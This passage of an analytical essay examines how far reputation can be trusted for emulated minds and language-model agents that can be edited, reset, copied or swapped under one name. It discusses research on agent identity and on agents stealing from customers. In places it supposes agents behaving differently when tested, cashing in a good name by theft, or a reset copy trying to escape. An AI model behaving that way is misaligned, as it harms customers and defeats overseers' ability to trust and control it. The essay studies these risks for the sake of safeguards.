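But that 2014 paper itself reports a failure to reduce fear, as do *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, from the same laboratory, and *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, a 2022 replication attempt by Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, the drug seemed to have worked until researchers compared the results with the placebo group's. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary effect. However, *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports a positive result from 2020, with 14 to 16 people in each group, and *Verbal manipulations of learning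 expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* cites a trial in which the drug reduced people's physical reactions to reminders of their own traumas.

A drug-free method has fared no better. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* describes a 2010 study in which volunteers saw a reminder and, ten minutes later, were repeatedly exposed to the signal without shocks. Their fear did not return. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* found that only a minority of later studies replicated this, and fear came back in one study of 244 people. So nobody can yet reliably remove the fear from a human memory. Someone editing an emulation would not be limited to pills and reminders, though, and could practise on copies.

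### Blame after forgetting

If somebody erases the bookkeeper's memory of the sale, the charity has to decide whether it can still blame the bookkeeper. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that personal identity follows the mind, not the body. In his example, a prince's mind wakes up in a cobbler's body, and the person in that body is now the prince. Locke held people responsible for past acts that they can remember as their own, so forgetting seems to remove the blame.

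Locke's view can still assign some blame to a person who has forgotten what they did. IAI's *Should people be punished for crimes they can't remember committing* considers a drinker who behaves badly and remembers nothing the next day. On Locke's view, the sober person is not the person who misbehaved, but is a kind of accomplice, because they chose to drink. A bookkeeper that had its memory of a crime erased would similarly have helped the culprit escape. But the drinker usually remembers choosing to drink, whereas the bookkeeper could also erase its memory of ordering the erasure, which would leave Locke with no accomplice to blame.

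In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit treats responsibility as a matter of degree. It depends on psychological connectedness, which is the number and strength of direct links between a person at two times, including memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. A convict with weaker links to the person who committed the crime may deserve less punishment. Parfit imagines a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at age 20, and suggests that this man may no longer deserve punishment. A bookkeeper that has lost its memory of one afternoon still has nearly all its links to the one that sold the list, so on Parfit's view it is only slightly less responsible. It would be much less responsible if an editor had also replaced most of its character.

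Courts rarely accept forgetting as an excuse. IAI's *Memory, Identity, and Responsibility* describes Vernon Madison, who murdered a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and, after several strokes, could no longer remember doing it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that forgetting a crime does not by itself rule out execution, but that being unable to understand the reason for the punishment can. The bookkeeper could read the evidence of the sale and understand why the charity was fining it, even with no memory of it.

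The closest human parallel is dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. Two or more distinct identities, known as alters, take control of a person at different times, and the person has large gaps in memory. Some experts doubt that the disorder exists. Behnke's *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder* compares three approaches that American courts have taken to defendants with the disorder.

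In a 1982 Ohio case, Robin Grimsley said that an alter called Jennifer had been in control when she drove drunk. The court held Grimsley responsible because Jennifer was conscious and acting by choice. Behnke calls this the "alter in control" approach. Under the "host" approach, the court looks at the dominant personality instead. In 1993, an appeals court ruled that the jury should have considered evidence that Bridget Denny-Shaffer's host personality was unaware that she had taken a newborn from a hospital. Under the "each alter" approach, which a Hawaiian court adopted in 1984, the court assesses every personality separately. The Hawaiian court did not explain what should happen if some were guilty and others innocent.

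Under the "alter in control" approach, a court would consider only the mind that made the sale, and would probably find the bookkeeper liable. Under the "host" approach, it might excuse the bookkeeper if the version that normally does the accounts knew nothing. The legal scholar Elyn Saks goes further and would excuse a defendant unless every alter took part in the crime or let it happen. She argues that alters are enough like people that punishing an innocent one is unjust. But if courts applied this rule to emulations, a thief could produce an innocent alter at any time by restarting a copy saved before the theft.

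Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, reply to Saks that alters are parts of one person. They point out that someone with complete amnesia still has the same parents and social security number, so losing memories does not make them a different person. They also argue that if a change of personality ended liability, criminals could plan their escape by changing themselves. The same objection applies to erasing memories. Suppose the bookkeeper earns 100 by selling the donor list, and there is an even chance that the charity finds out and fines it 300. The bookkeeper then loses 50 on average. If forgetting were an excuse and an erasure cost 10, the bookkeeper would gain 90. Holding it liable despite the erasure removes that incentive, because it can fear a future fine even if it expects to have forgotten the reason.

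Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's argument that two alters are the same person works less well for copies of an emulation. It relies on the alters sharing a brain and memories that nobody else has, but an emulation's copies can all have the same memories and run on different machines. A charity would do better to assign liability by copy history. Every copy descended from the bookkeeper that made the sale would be liable, whatever it remembered, and a copy that branched off before the sale would not.

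The bank, however, wants to predict behavior. A copy that branched off the day before the sale is innocent, but it had almost the same character as the mind that made the sale, so the bank should trust it less. Forgetting is no reason to trust the bookkeeper more, either. The earlier trust estimate of about 0.30, based on ten kept promises and one broken one, does not depend on what the mind remembers. If remembering its punishment would have made the bookkeeper more careful, the bank should trust it even less once it has forgotten.

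### Deleting entries from the public record

If the charity's own files show the sale, the bank can learn about it regardless of what the bookkeeper remembers. Deleting those files is a separate attack, and it can do wider damage because it changes how every mind with a record behaves. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that is either honest or opportunistic. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality in each period and can erase the result at little cost. Customers see the remaining entries but not how many are missing.

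Pei proves that if firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm gains almost nothing from reputation in any equilibrium, even when most firms are honest. Since a firm can erase its bad periods, customers learn mainly from the length of its clean record. They expect long-lived honest firms to have long records, so they put little trust in a short one, and a firm would have to behave well for a very long time to convince them.

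An opportunistic firm that can erase bad entries will put only limited effort into building a clean record. Suppose high quality costs it 0.5 per period, erasing an entry costs 0.1, and it values the next period at 99% of the present one. Cheating and erasing saves it 0.4 and leaves its record unchanged. An honest period is worthwhile only if it raises the firm's average future payoff by at least 0.4/99, or about 0.004. In Pei's version of the product-choice game, that average can't exceed 1.5 with these costs, so it can rise by that amount only about 370 times. If customers need to see a thousand clean entries, the firm has no reason to supply them all.

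Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds a similar problem in large populations whose members keep changing partners. Very long-lived players almost never cooperate if they can erase entries from their own records. Very short-lived players don't cooperate either, because they have too little time to benefit from a good record. Players with lifespans in between can sustain some cooperation, for example if they can only erase entries and cheating gains them more against a cooperative partner than against one who also cheats. An emulation that never ages and works fast could easily live too long to fall in this middle range.

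Adding false entries also destroys cooperation among long-lived players if records are noisy. If genuine entries reveal conduct perfectly, cooperation can survive, because players can refuse to cooperate with anyone whose record shows even one betrayal, and adding entries can't hide a betrayal.

Both models assume that nobody can see how many entries are missing. The charity could number the bookkeeper's monthly reports and send copies to somebody the bookkeeper can't bribe, so that a deleted report would leave a visible gap.

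### Agreed forgetting

Some forgetting makes a mind easier to trust. A bookkeeper that leaves the bank with clients' account details in its memory could sell them, reveal them by accident, or have them stolen years later. If the chance of a leak is 2% a month, the chance of at least one in five years is about 70%. The bank and the bookkeeper could agree beforehand that the operator will reset the bookkeeper to its state before the job. After the reset, its memory poses no further risk, so the bank can safely show it more than it would show a human. Shulman's inspection teams would rely on a similar arrangement.

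A full reset is probably safer for this purpose than erasing selected memories, because Yang and colleagues found that a forgotten memory in flies can leave a trace that reminders revive. The agreement also has to cover every state saved during the job, or someone could restart one and ask it for the account details.

The bank could abuse such an agreement. If the bookkeeper discovers that the bank is defrauding its customers, the bank could use a reset to erase that knowledge. The reset would also erase the bookkeeper's memory of its own good work, so it couldn't contradict the bank if the bank refused it a fair reference. Before the reset, the two could agree on an account of which promises the bookkeeper kept and broke, without the clients' details, and deposit it with a third party. The agreement could also let the bookkeeper report a crime before it forgets.

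A later employer can then tell an agreed gap from a suspicious one, because the agreement was made before the job and an account of the missing period survives elsewhere. Suppose 2% of reliable minds and 20% of unreliable ones have an unexplained gap. Finding one should lower the estimated probability that a mind is reliable from 0.90 to about 0.47.

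## Learning from software agents that can be changed under the same name

Customers of software agents already face a version of the bank's problem. A language-model agent is a language model, such as GPT or Claude, inside a program that gives it instructions, tools and memory so it can do jobs such as booking travel or making payments. Its operator can replace any of these parts overnight while the agent keeps its name and customer ratings.

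### Why ratings may not describe the agent

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for agents like these. The operator can swap an agent's parts separately, change its personality by rewriting a page of instructions, and wipe or edit its memories, which are stored separately. Copying or replacing an agent costs almost nothing. They conclude that agents meet none of the eight conditions that reputation needs. The last column below applies the same conditions to emulations.

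| What reputation needs | Why agents may lack it | Would an emulation lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same party over time | The operator can swap the parts behind the name | Yes, if edits are easy |
| Past conduct that predicts future conduct | A new model or new instructions can change conduct | Only after some edits |
| Repeated dealings | A replacement may turn up next time | Sometimes, with short-lived copies |
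| Memory on both sides | The operator can wipe the agent's memory | Yes, after a reset |
| Conduct that others can observe | The agent may behave differently during tests | Sometimes, as with humans |
| Punishment that matters to the offender | The agent feels no loss and learns nothing lasting | Mostly not |
| New names that cost something | A fresh agent is almost free | Yes, if copies are cheap |
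| Others who learn from a punishment | Agents don't absorb each other's experience | Mostly not |

The simplest abuse is to earn good ratings with an expensive model and then run a cheaper one under the same name. Often the model changes without any intent to deceive, because companies that rent out models update them without notice. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, attaches ratings to an agent's wallet address, so the agent keeps its ratings even when the operator changes everything behind that address.

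An operator with bad ratings can instead drop the name and start again. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Friedman and Resnick that if new names are free, no arrangement works better than making every newcomer earn trust under harsh terms. Honest newcomers then face those terms because other people misbehave and change names. Emulations would have the same problem unless a reliable copy history showed which new names belonged to old offenders.

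### What an emulation would have that an agent lacks

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. If a customer fines an agent for bad work, the agent may apologize, but the lesson lasts only as long as a description of the fine stays in its memory store or in the text it is working from. An emulated brain would keep changing as it ran. An emulated bookkeeper that lost a month's pay would remember the loss, dislike it, and probably behave differently next time.

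An operator could remove this advantage by restarting the bookkeeper from the same saved state every morning. Each copy would then begin the day as if nobody had ever punished it. Such emulations would respond to punishment more like language-model agents than like people.

Fixed weights make punishment less useful for discipline, but they also make past conduct more informative, because the model cannot drift. Hu and colleagues mostly overlook this benefit. If the instructions and memories stay fixed too, a thousand past jobs are very good evidence about the next similar job, until someone replaces the weights, instructions or memories.

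Hu and colleagues also ask more of punishment than the models of reputation described earlier do, because they want the offender to feel it. In the product-choice game, whoever controls the firm's conduct only has to lose money after a lapse, and an agent's operator can fill that role. Hu and colleagues accept punishing the operator for most of today's agents, but they expect it to fail as agents hire other agents and as some come to run without any owner. An emulation might be easier to punish directly, since it could own property and fear losing it.

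### Their answers to objections

Reputation works for people even though their characters change, but Hu and colleagues argue that the human case differs in kind from that of software agents. Nobody can copy a human for free, reset one, or silently put somebody else behind the same name, and humans feel consequences and learn from them. Emulations could be copied, reset or replaced like software agents, but they would feel consequences and learn from them like humans. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether reputation would work for emulations, and a counterparty has to consider each difference separately.

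Another objection is that corporations have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's shareholders, executives and employees have bodies and suffer if the company's name is ruined. This seems right, but it weakens their argument considerably. A company can replace all its staff and keep its name, and customers can still rely on the name if its owners would lose by letting standards slip. The same could hold for an agent or an emulation whose owner has enough to lose.

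Their answer to people who expect models to become safer is stronger. Good behaviour by one combination of model, instructions and tools doesn't guarantee good behaviour by the next. The same applies to edited emulations. Their argument about models that keep learning is less convincing. They object that such models would change all the time, but people also change gradually, and we still rely on their reputations.

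Hu and colleagues note that a reputation system has worked among simulated agents whose identities and parts stayed stable. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust ratings that follow only a name, but it doesn't show that reputation is useless for every agent that can be changed. That depends on how often the agent is changed and how much the changes alter its conduct. Researchers have begun to measure how much changes alter conduct.

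### How much a new model changes conduct

The most direct test is reported in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Three language models from different developers received the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields and had to stand by its choice when challenged. Including repetitions and comparison conditions, the experiment took 5,760 runs.

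Before seeing a dilemma, every model promised strong or absolute compliance in every run, but the best model broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and the worst in 6.2%. Two of the three possible swaps between models changed compliance by more than chance would easily explain, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The third changed it by only 0.7 points, about as much as running the same model twice did. The evidence for the 2.5-point change is weak, since the margin of error is almost as large as the change itself and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

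Even differences this small can decide whether a deal is worth taking. The bank's earlier deal, which could gain 5 or lose 100, would gain about 2 on average if the bookkeeper broke its promises at the best model's rate, but lose about 1.5 at the worst model's rate. The bank would also struggle to notice the swap from ordinary work. By a standard statistical calculation, it would need to see about 600 decisions from each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that size.

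The equivalent of this swap for an emulation would be putting one person's memories into another person's brain. The small change in conduct is a little surprising, though all three developers had presumably trained their models to follow rules. The shared memories and the description of the assistant together raised one model's compliance by only 5.8 points and made no clear difference to the other two. A counterparty should not assume that an edited emulation will resist temptation just because it remembers doing so for years.

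### A change that nobody intended

In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul referred to Paul as someone else when its user greeted it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces this to the program around the model, Claude Opus 4.5. The program supplied the description of Paul at the start of a session but left it out on later turns, although the model could still see the whole conversation.

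Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in 40 sessions, each with one or more automated check-in messages before a human spoke. Signs of the failure appeared in 37 of them, and in none of 20 sessions in which the program supplied the description every time. But none of 20 agents without the description treated Paul as somebody else if they had first had a rich conversation with a human instead of an automated check-in.

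The change was also easy to miss. In a follow-up, 18 affected agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. When somebody asked who they were talking to, only one of the 18 still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the description in place. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring rule after the raters disagreed, but the original rule gave a similar result.

An agent that calls itself Claude may be just as honest as one that calls itself Paul, so this is not evidence about reliability. But the earlier method for estimating the hidden edit rate lists only people who might want to edit a mind, so it misses changes like Paul's, which nobody wanted. The bank should add a row for accidents, such as a faulty restart or an update that fails to load part of a saved state, and ask how the operator would notice one.

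### Tests of a stable identity

Other researchers have tried to measure identity more broadly. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, ran five experiments on agents built from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and scored each on five measures:

| Measure | What it tests | Experiments with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Giving the expected name and role after repeated starts | 0 of 5 |
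| Continuity | Recalling facts from earlier in a session | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Answering reworded questions in the same way | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Describing itself and its goals alike across sessions | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | Returning to its original state after a disturbance | 1 of 5 |

Every other score was zero. Hu and colleagues treat the zeros for identifiability as direct evidence that agents lack a persistent identity. Perrier and Bennett are more careful, writing that the result doesn't mean a total lack of identity and that a less strict scoring rule might give a different figure. Some agents that scored zero for identifiability also planned well when they had suitable tools, so a counterparty who cares about the work may not need to care much whether an agent gives its name correctly.

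For a newer benchmark, described in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) wrote 16 invented identities, each with a name, a predecessor, a mission, values and rules for who may change them. They installed each identity in three versions of GPT-5.6 and asked each resulting agent 32 questions, which produced 1,536 answers. The agents included the predecessor's name in all 48 answers when asked for it directly, but in one of 48 when asked to describe who they were and where they came from.

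The agents still had the information. In a follow-up with eight of the identities, seven answers gave the agent's name, its predecessor and what it usually called its collaborator when the request listed those details, while none did when the request was open. The bank should therefore ask an emulated bookkeeper exactly which saved state it came from and who has edited it since, because the bookkeeper could leave this out of a general interview without intending to deceive.

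One version of GPT-5.6 was also better at recalling the identity than at applying its values and habits to new decisions. Another AI model graded the answers and gave it an average of 76% for recall and 56% for application. The three versions scored between 53% and 70% on resisting false claims about who they were. These percentages are rough, since the overall average fell by 12.5 points when a different model graded half of the same answers. Zhao and Zhao never replaced the model behind a running agent, so their benchmark doesn't show how well an identity survives that change.

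### Letting old evidence expire

If a swap can change an agent's conduct without anyone noticing, one remedy is to stop counting evidence from before the swap. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that agents publish claims with conditions attached. An agent might claim to summarise a certain kind of contract correctly 91% of the time, and list the test that produced the figure, the test's date and size, the agent's version number, and an expiry date thirty days away. As soon as the version number changed, the earlier evidence would no longer count and the agent would have to pass new tests. Customers could also check the agent by slipping in tasks whose answers they already knew.

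Mittal proves that honest and dishonest claims can be told apart only if a provider loses more than it gains by keeping up a false claim. In a simulation with good providers that succeed 92% of the time and poor ones that succeed 55% of the time, overclaiming nearly vanished once the loss exceeded the gain. Mittal has not tried the scheme on real agents. It also depends on honest version numbers, so an operator who swaps the model without changing the number can keep the old evidence. Hu and colleagues would prevent this by tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its parts.

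Cancelling the whole track record is blunt, even when the operator reports the change. If a typing upgrade cancelled ten kept promises, the bookkeeper would have to keep ten more to regain the bank's trust, instead of the four that the earlier rule required for an edit with a 10% chance of damage. The bank's deal needs six kept promises before it makes a profit, so at one important promise a month, an owner who honestly reported the upgrade would lose about six months of that business. Owners would learn to hide upgrades, or to put off repairs that would make their workers safer.

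A better rule would be to suspend the old record until a test showed how much of it still applied. Kang and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one under realistic pressure, and accepting the change if the two versions differ no more than two runs of the same version do. This might take 600 decisions, which would be impractical for a human bookkeeper, but an emulation's operator could split them among many copies. The bank would then cancel only the evidence that the test contradicted.

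Letting a record expire when the mind is changed also gives the owner less reason to protect that record just before the change. An owner who plans to upgrade the bookkeeper next week knows that its current record will soon lose its value, and may prefer to exploit its good reputation while it lasts.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's temptation to steal from its customers. The agent's reputation consists of a score and the depth of the record behind it, and both bring in business. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with little or no reputation. An agent with a better reputation would lose more future fees by stealing, but it also has more money to steal.

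Which effect is stronger depends on a simple comparison, at least when each job changes the reputation very little. Let *f* be the fee as a share of the money entrusted, *t* the share the agent could steal, and *b* the value it gives the next period relative to this one. If the agent handles an amount *v* in every period, honest work is worth *fv* / (1 − *b*) in total, and stealing brings in *tv* once. Temptation therefore grows with reputation if

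*t* > *f* / (1 − *b*).

Suppose the fee is 6%, the agent could steal 70%, and it values the next period at 90% of this one. The right-hand side is then 60%, so a better reputation makes stealing more tempting. The table includes a cost of 5 for starting again and leaves out whatever the agent earns afterwards. In the last two columns, the agent also has to put down a deposit of 20% of the money it handles, which it loses if it steals. Locking up the deposit costs the agent 3% of it per period.

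| Money entrusted | Honest work | Stealing | Honest work with a deposit | Stealing with a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 65 | 54 | 45 |

Without a deposit, the agent is honest until its reputation brings in more than 50 per period, and then it steals. The deposit makes honest work pay better in every row. With these numbers, any deposit above about 14% would be enough, however much money the agent handled.

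Patience matters just as much. An agent that weighted the next period at 95% of this one would value honest work with 100 at 120, above the 65 from stealing, so it would need no deposit. An edit that lowered the 95% to 90% would make it steal.

A larger deposit can make honest work less attractive compared with stealing. Suppose the agent values the next period at 95% of this one and could earn 6% per period on the money it has locked up. The earnings it gives up over time are then worth more than the deposit. In the simplified version of the model, this effect is never large enough to make an honest agent steal. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit can lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because each extra customer is worth less to them. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

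Gatta and colleagues find that an agent with an established reputation generally has more reason to steal if it can keep part of its record afterwards than if it has to start again from almost nothing. An emulation's owner might try to keep its record by making an excuse. Suppose the bookkeeper steals, and its owner blames a hidden edit, reloads last month's saved state and asks the bank to judge the bookkeeper by its nine honest years. The excuse may be true, but if the bank always accepts such excuses, an owner can profit from a theft and keep the reputation that made the theft possible.

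A deposit deters only the party that would lose it. It wouldn't deter an intruder who edits the bookkeeper, because the money is the owner's. The deposit would remain in place after an upgrade that cancels the track record, so the owner would still have something to lose in the week before the change. If the bank receives the deposit after a theft, its possible loss also falls. A deposit of 20 would cut that loss from 100 to 80, and the deal would stay worth taking up to a hidden edit rate of about 5.9%, instead of 4.8%.

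## Drafting a promise to stay unmodified

A deposit works only if both sides agree on what would forfeit it. If the bookkeeper promises the bank to stay the same, the two may later disagree about whether a typing upgrade, treatment for depression or two years of ordinary experience broke the promise. The bank could ask for a more definite promise, and the table lists four possibilities, from strictest to loosest.

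| Promise | What it protects against | Cost to the mind | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular resets to a tested saved state | Edits and drift since the last reset | Lost memories, no growth | Every copy repeats a flaw in the saved state |
| No edits, but free learning | Sudden deliberate change | No upgrades, perhaps no treatment | The mind drifts, or somebody steers what it learns |
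| Edits only with the counterparty's consent | Edits the counterparty thinks risky | Somebody else has a veto over its character | The counterparty abuses the veto |
| Edits allowed but always disclosed | Reliance on an outdated record | Less privacy, some lost business | The news arrives too late |

Only resets stop drift, so under the other three promises the bank has to keep watching recent conduct, even if nobody edits the mind.

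### Resets to a tested saved state

Shulman's proposal, mentioned earlier, is to use only short-lived copies of a well-tested saved state. Shulman adds that this could make the mind better at its job. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so an operator could save a mind at its best and start every short task from that state. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

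The most ambitious use is a treaty between two countries that distrust each other. Each would like to inspect the other for banned weapons, but neither wants to admit spies. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams made up of copies that each side trusts, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Any inspector could raise the alarm alone, but messages to the outside would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Regular resets would erase everything else the inspectors had learned, so a country could let them see its defences without helping an enemy plan an attack.

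Resets would also help the bank. Suppose the hidden edit rate is again 0.02 per promise, the saved state is certainly reliable, and the operator resets the bookkeeper to it after every five promises. The chance that somebody has edited the running copy is zero at the first promise and about 8% at the fifth, so the bank's trust never falls below 0.92. Without resets, even a perfect record could not raise that trust above 0.90.

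In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that a workforce of brief copies of one mind would innovate much less. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The operator then has to pick one version for every job, and the version that does best on average may do each job much worse than a specialist would. Evolution has also long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them even more loyal would mean losing something else, such as mental agility. He argues that most of the benefits are available more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. Emulations could even agree to the terms of their lives before anybody creates them.

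Shulman's scheme leaves some room for learning, because the operator can take a new snapshot once a mind has learned what a longer job requires. Suppose the bookkeeper would get 0.5% better at its work each week. A year without resets would make it about 30% better, and weekly resets to the same state would lose nearly all of that gain. An operator who saved a new state every three months would keep most of it, but would have to test each new state, and the saved states would still drift in quarterly steps. Hanson's objection is therefore strong for a scientist or a negotiator and weak for a night guard or a treaty inspector. A bookkeeper is probably somewhere in between, because it has to learn new tax rules every year but can keep using the same double-entry method.

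For the mind itself, a reset may amount to death. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward saying the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying the person dies. But that copy continues from the moment the original ended. When an operator deletes a working copy at five o'clock and replaces it from a state saved before work, nobody continues from the moment of deletion. Shulman thinks some people would accept this anyway, either because losing a day seems no worse than forgetting a night's drinking, or because they care enough about a cause to die for it.

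A copy that accepted the arrangement at nine in the morning may feel differently at half past four. It would then have a strong reason to escape and nothing to lose by trying, so the tests should cover the end of the working day.

Resets also let a thief retry the same lie. Suppose a certain lie fools the bookkeeper one time in a hundred. If the bookkeeper remembered the failed attempts, it would soon stop taking the thief's calls. But if it starts afresh every morning, the thief can try daily, and the lie has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred days. The bank should require each new copy to read a log of who has contacted the earlier ones.

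### No edits, but free learning

If the bookkeeper promises only that nobody will edit it, it keeps its memories and can get better at its job. This protects the bank from overnight changes but not from slow ones. Atherton and colleagues found that people's standing on the main personality traits shifts noticeably over twelve years. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated mind lives through twelve years in less than five days. The promise should therefore expire after a set amount of subjective time, and the bank should then test the mind again.

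The wording also has to cover owners who change a mind without editing it. An owner who wants a more ruthless bookkeeper could run 1,000 unedited copies for a year, keep the most ruthless one and delete the others. Suppose a year's drift typically moves ruthlessness by 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The most ruthless copy will have moved by about 0.32, and a second round from that copy would bring the total to about 0.64. That is more than the difference in conscientiousness between the average 15-year-old and the average 90-year-old. Shulman suggests improving education by a similar kind of selection.

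A useful promise would therefore also rule out choosing among copies by temperament and staging experiences to reshape the mind, as Emma's engineers did with her. The owner has to sign it too, because the bookkeeper can't honestly promise that nobody else will edit it.

Keeping this promise could put the bookkeeper at a disadvantage if rival minds accept upgrades. It may also prevent the bookkeeper from treating an illness, unless the contract includes an exception.

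### Who may release the mind

Requiring the bank's consent would allow useful upgrades and treatment, and the bank could test an edited copy before agreeing. But a bank that knows the bookkeeper is desperate to escape a depression could demand lower wages in return for consent, or insist on an extra edit that makes the bookkeeper more loyal to the bank than to its other clients. If every client has a veto, the promise may forbid nearly every edit. When twenty clients each independently approve an edit 95% of the time, they all approve it only 36% of the time. A better promise would limit the grounds for refusal and let a neutral arbiter settle disputes.

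The bookkeeper might also want someone to hold it to the promise if it changes its mind. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." Years later, his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke it.

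Most people think that someone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to them. On this view, a friend who promised never to give a smoker a cigarette can refuse when the smoker later asks for one, because craving clouds the smoker's judgment. The middle-aged Russian, however, is calm and means what he says. Parfit suggests that his wife might still reasonably feel bound, because the young man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her, just as a dying friend could not later release someone who had promised to look after his children.

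A friend who holds the password to the bookkeeper's settings, and has promised never to let the bookkeeper weaken its own honesty, would be in the wife's position. Unlike her, the friend could restart a copy of the bookkeeper from the day of the promise and ask it whether to let the later version make the change. The copy's answer would be informative but not decisive, since the copy would not have experienced whatever changed the later version's mind.

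The bank can release the bookkeeper from what it owes the bank, but not from what it promised other clients. It is less clear whether the later bookkeeper is bound at all. Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. They can promise to help you and all your later selves, but they can't so easily promise on behalf of their own later selves. If so, long-term promises would be weaker the more their maker changes.

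Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that this principle undermines the example. If the young man can't bind his later self, he has no right to give away land that the later self will inherit. After twenty years, his wife has presumably changed too, so her promise may have lapsed along with his, and perhaps their marriage vows as well. The older man also keeps many of the young man's memories and traits, which should give him at least some right to release her. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

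A contract can avoid much of this trouble by covering a short term and tying the obligation to things the later mind wants to keep. Over one subjective year, an unedited bookkeeper would normally change so little that even on Parfit's view it would have no excuse for breaking the promise. If a later bookkeeper still uses the name, draws the wages and expects the deposit back, it can hardly disown the promise that came with them. At the end of the term it could renew the promise, or return the bank's money and edit itself however it likes, as long as its record showed the change.

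### Illness and moral growth

In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, LoadBear sets out a contract for a fictional emulation. Anyone may run the emulation if they keep to the contract's terms. Nobody may edit it without its permission, unless a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary as the least bad option. Restoring an earlier state also needs its prior consent, because doing so is much the same as deleting the running copy. Consent counts only if the emulation is competent to give it, so an operator can't get it drunk and hold it to what it agreed to then. The contract also guarantees it uncensored contact with at least one outside body, such as a government, so that it can report violations.

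A promise to a bank needs similar exceptions. An illness might lead the bookkeeper to refuse treatment it would normally want, or to ask for an edit it would normally refuse. While it is well, it could name two doctors whom neither the bank nor the owner pays, and say which treatments they may authorise. Restoring a state from before the illness avoids an edit but erases everything since, and if the cause was already in that state, the illness will probably return. After treatment or restoration, the bank should test the bookkeeper as it would after any edit.

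Moral growth is harder to write into a contract. People sometimes abandon ideals because they have learned something, whereas the Russian's wife assumes that her husband's ideals decayed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill worries that people who can edit their own minds will fix some of their values permanently. An extremist might do this to prove their loyalty to a party, and ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make their hatred of unpopular views unshakeable. Some values would persist because they include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting to. MacAskill thinks the danger is greatest when these people will hold power for a very long time.

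This problem is most severe with resets, because a mind that returns to the same state every evening can never be persuaded of anything for longer than a day. When the mind is a single bookkeeper, the loss falls mainly on the bookkeeper. But Shulman points out that an entire police force or army could be copied from a single saved state, and that it could protect a totalitarian constitution as well as a liberal one.

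Letting the mind learn freely avoids most of this, because a mind that may not edit its values can still reason its way out of them. The bank may not like its conclusions. For example, a bookkeeper might conclude, without any edits, that the bank's lending is immoral. The promise could allow that conclusion but require the bookkeeper to give notice and hand over the accounts before acting on it.

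### Telling clients about every edit

A mind that only has to disclose its edits keeps the most freedom, but it still gives up some privacy. A client who learns that an emulated bookkeeper was edited to treat a gambling problem may never trust it with cash again. The bookkeeper could instead give the details to an independent tester, who would tell clients only that an edit had taken place and whether the bookkeeper's conduct had changed. Notice should come before the edit, because otherwise money could go missing before clients learn of the change.

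*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) shows that society can be worse off when clients can see that a firm's name has been sold. An owner who is about to retire has no future customers to please, but still has a reason to work hard if somebody will buy the firm's good name. Buyers pay for the name because clients go on trusting it. Tadelis finds that if changes of ownership become public, the market for names can collapse, leaving the retiring owner without that incentive.

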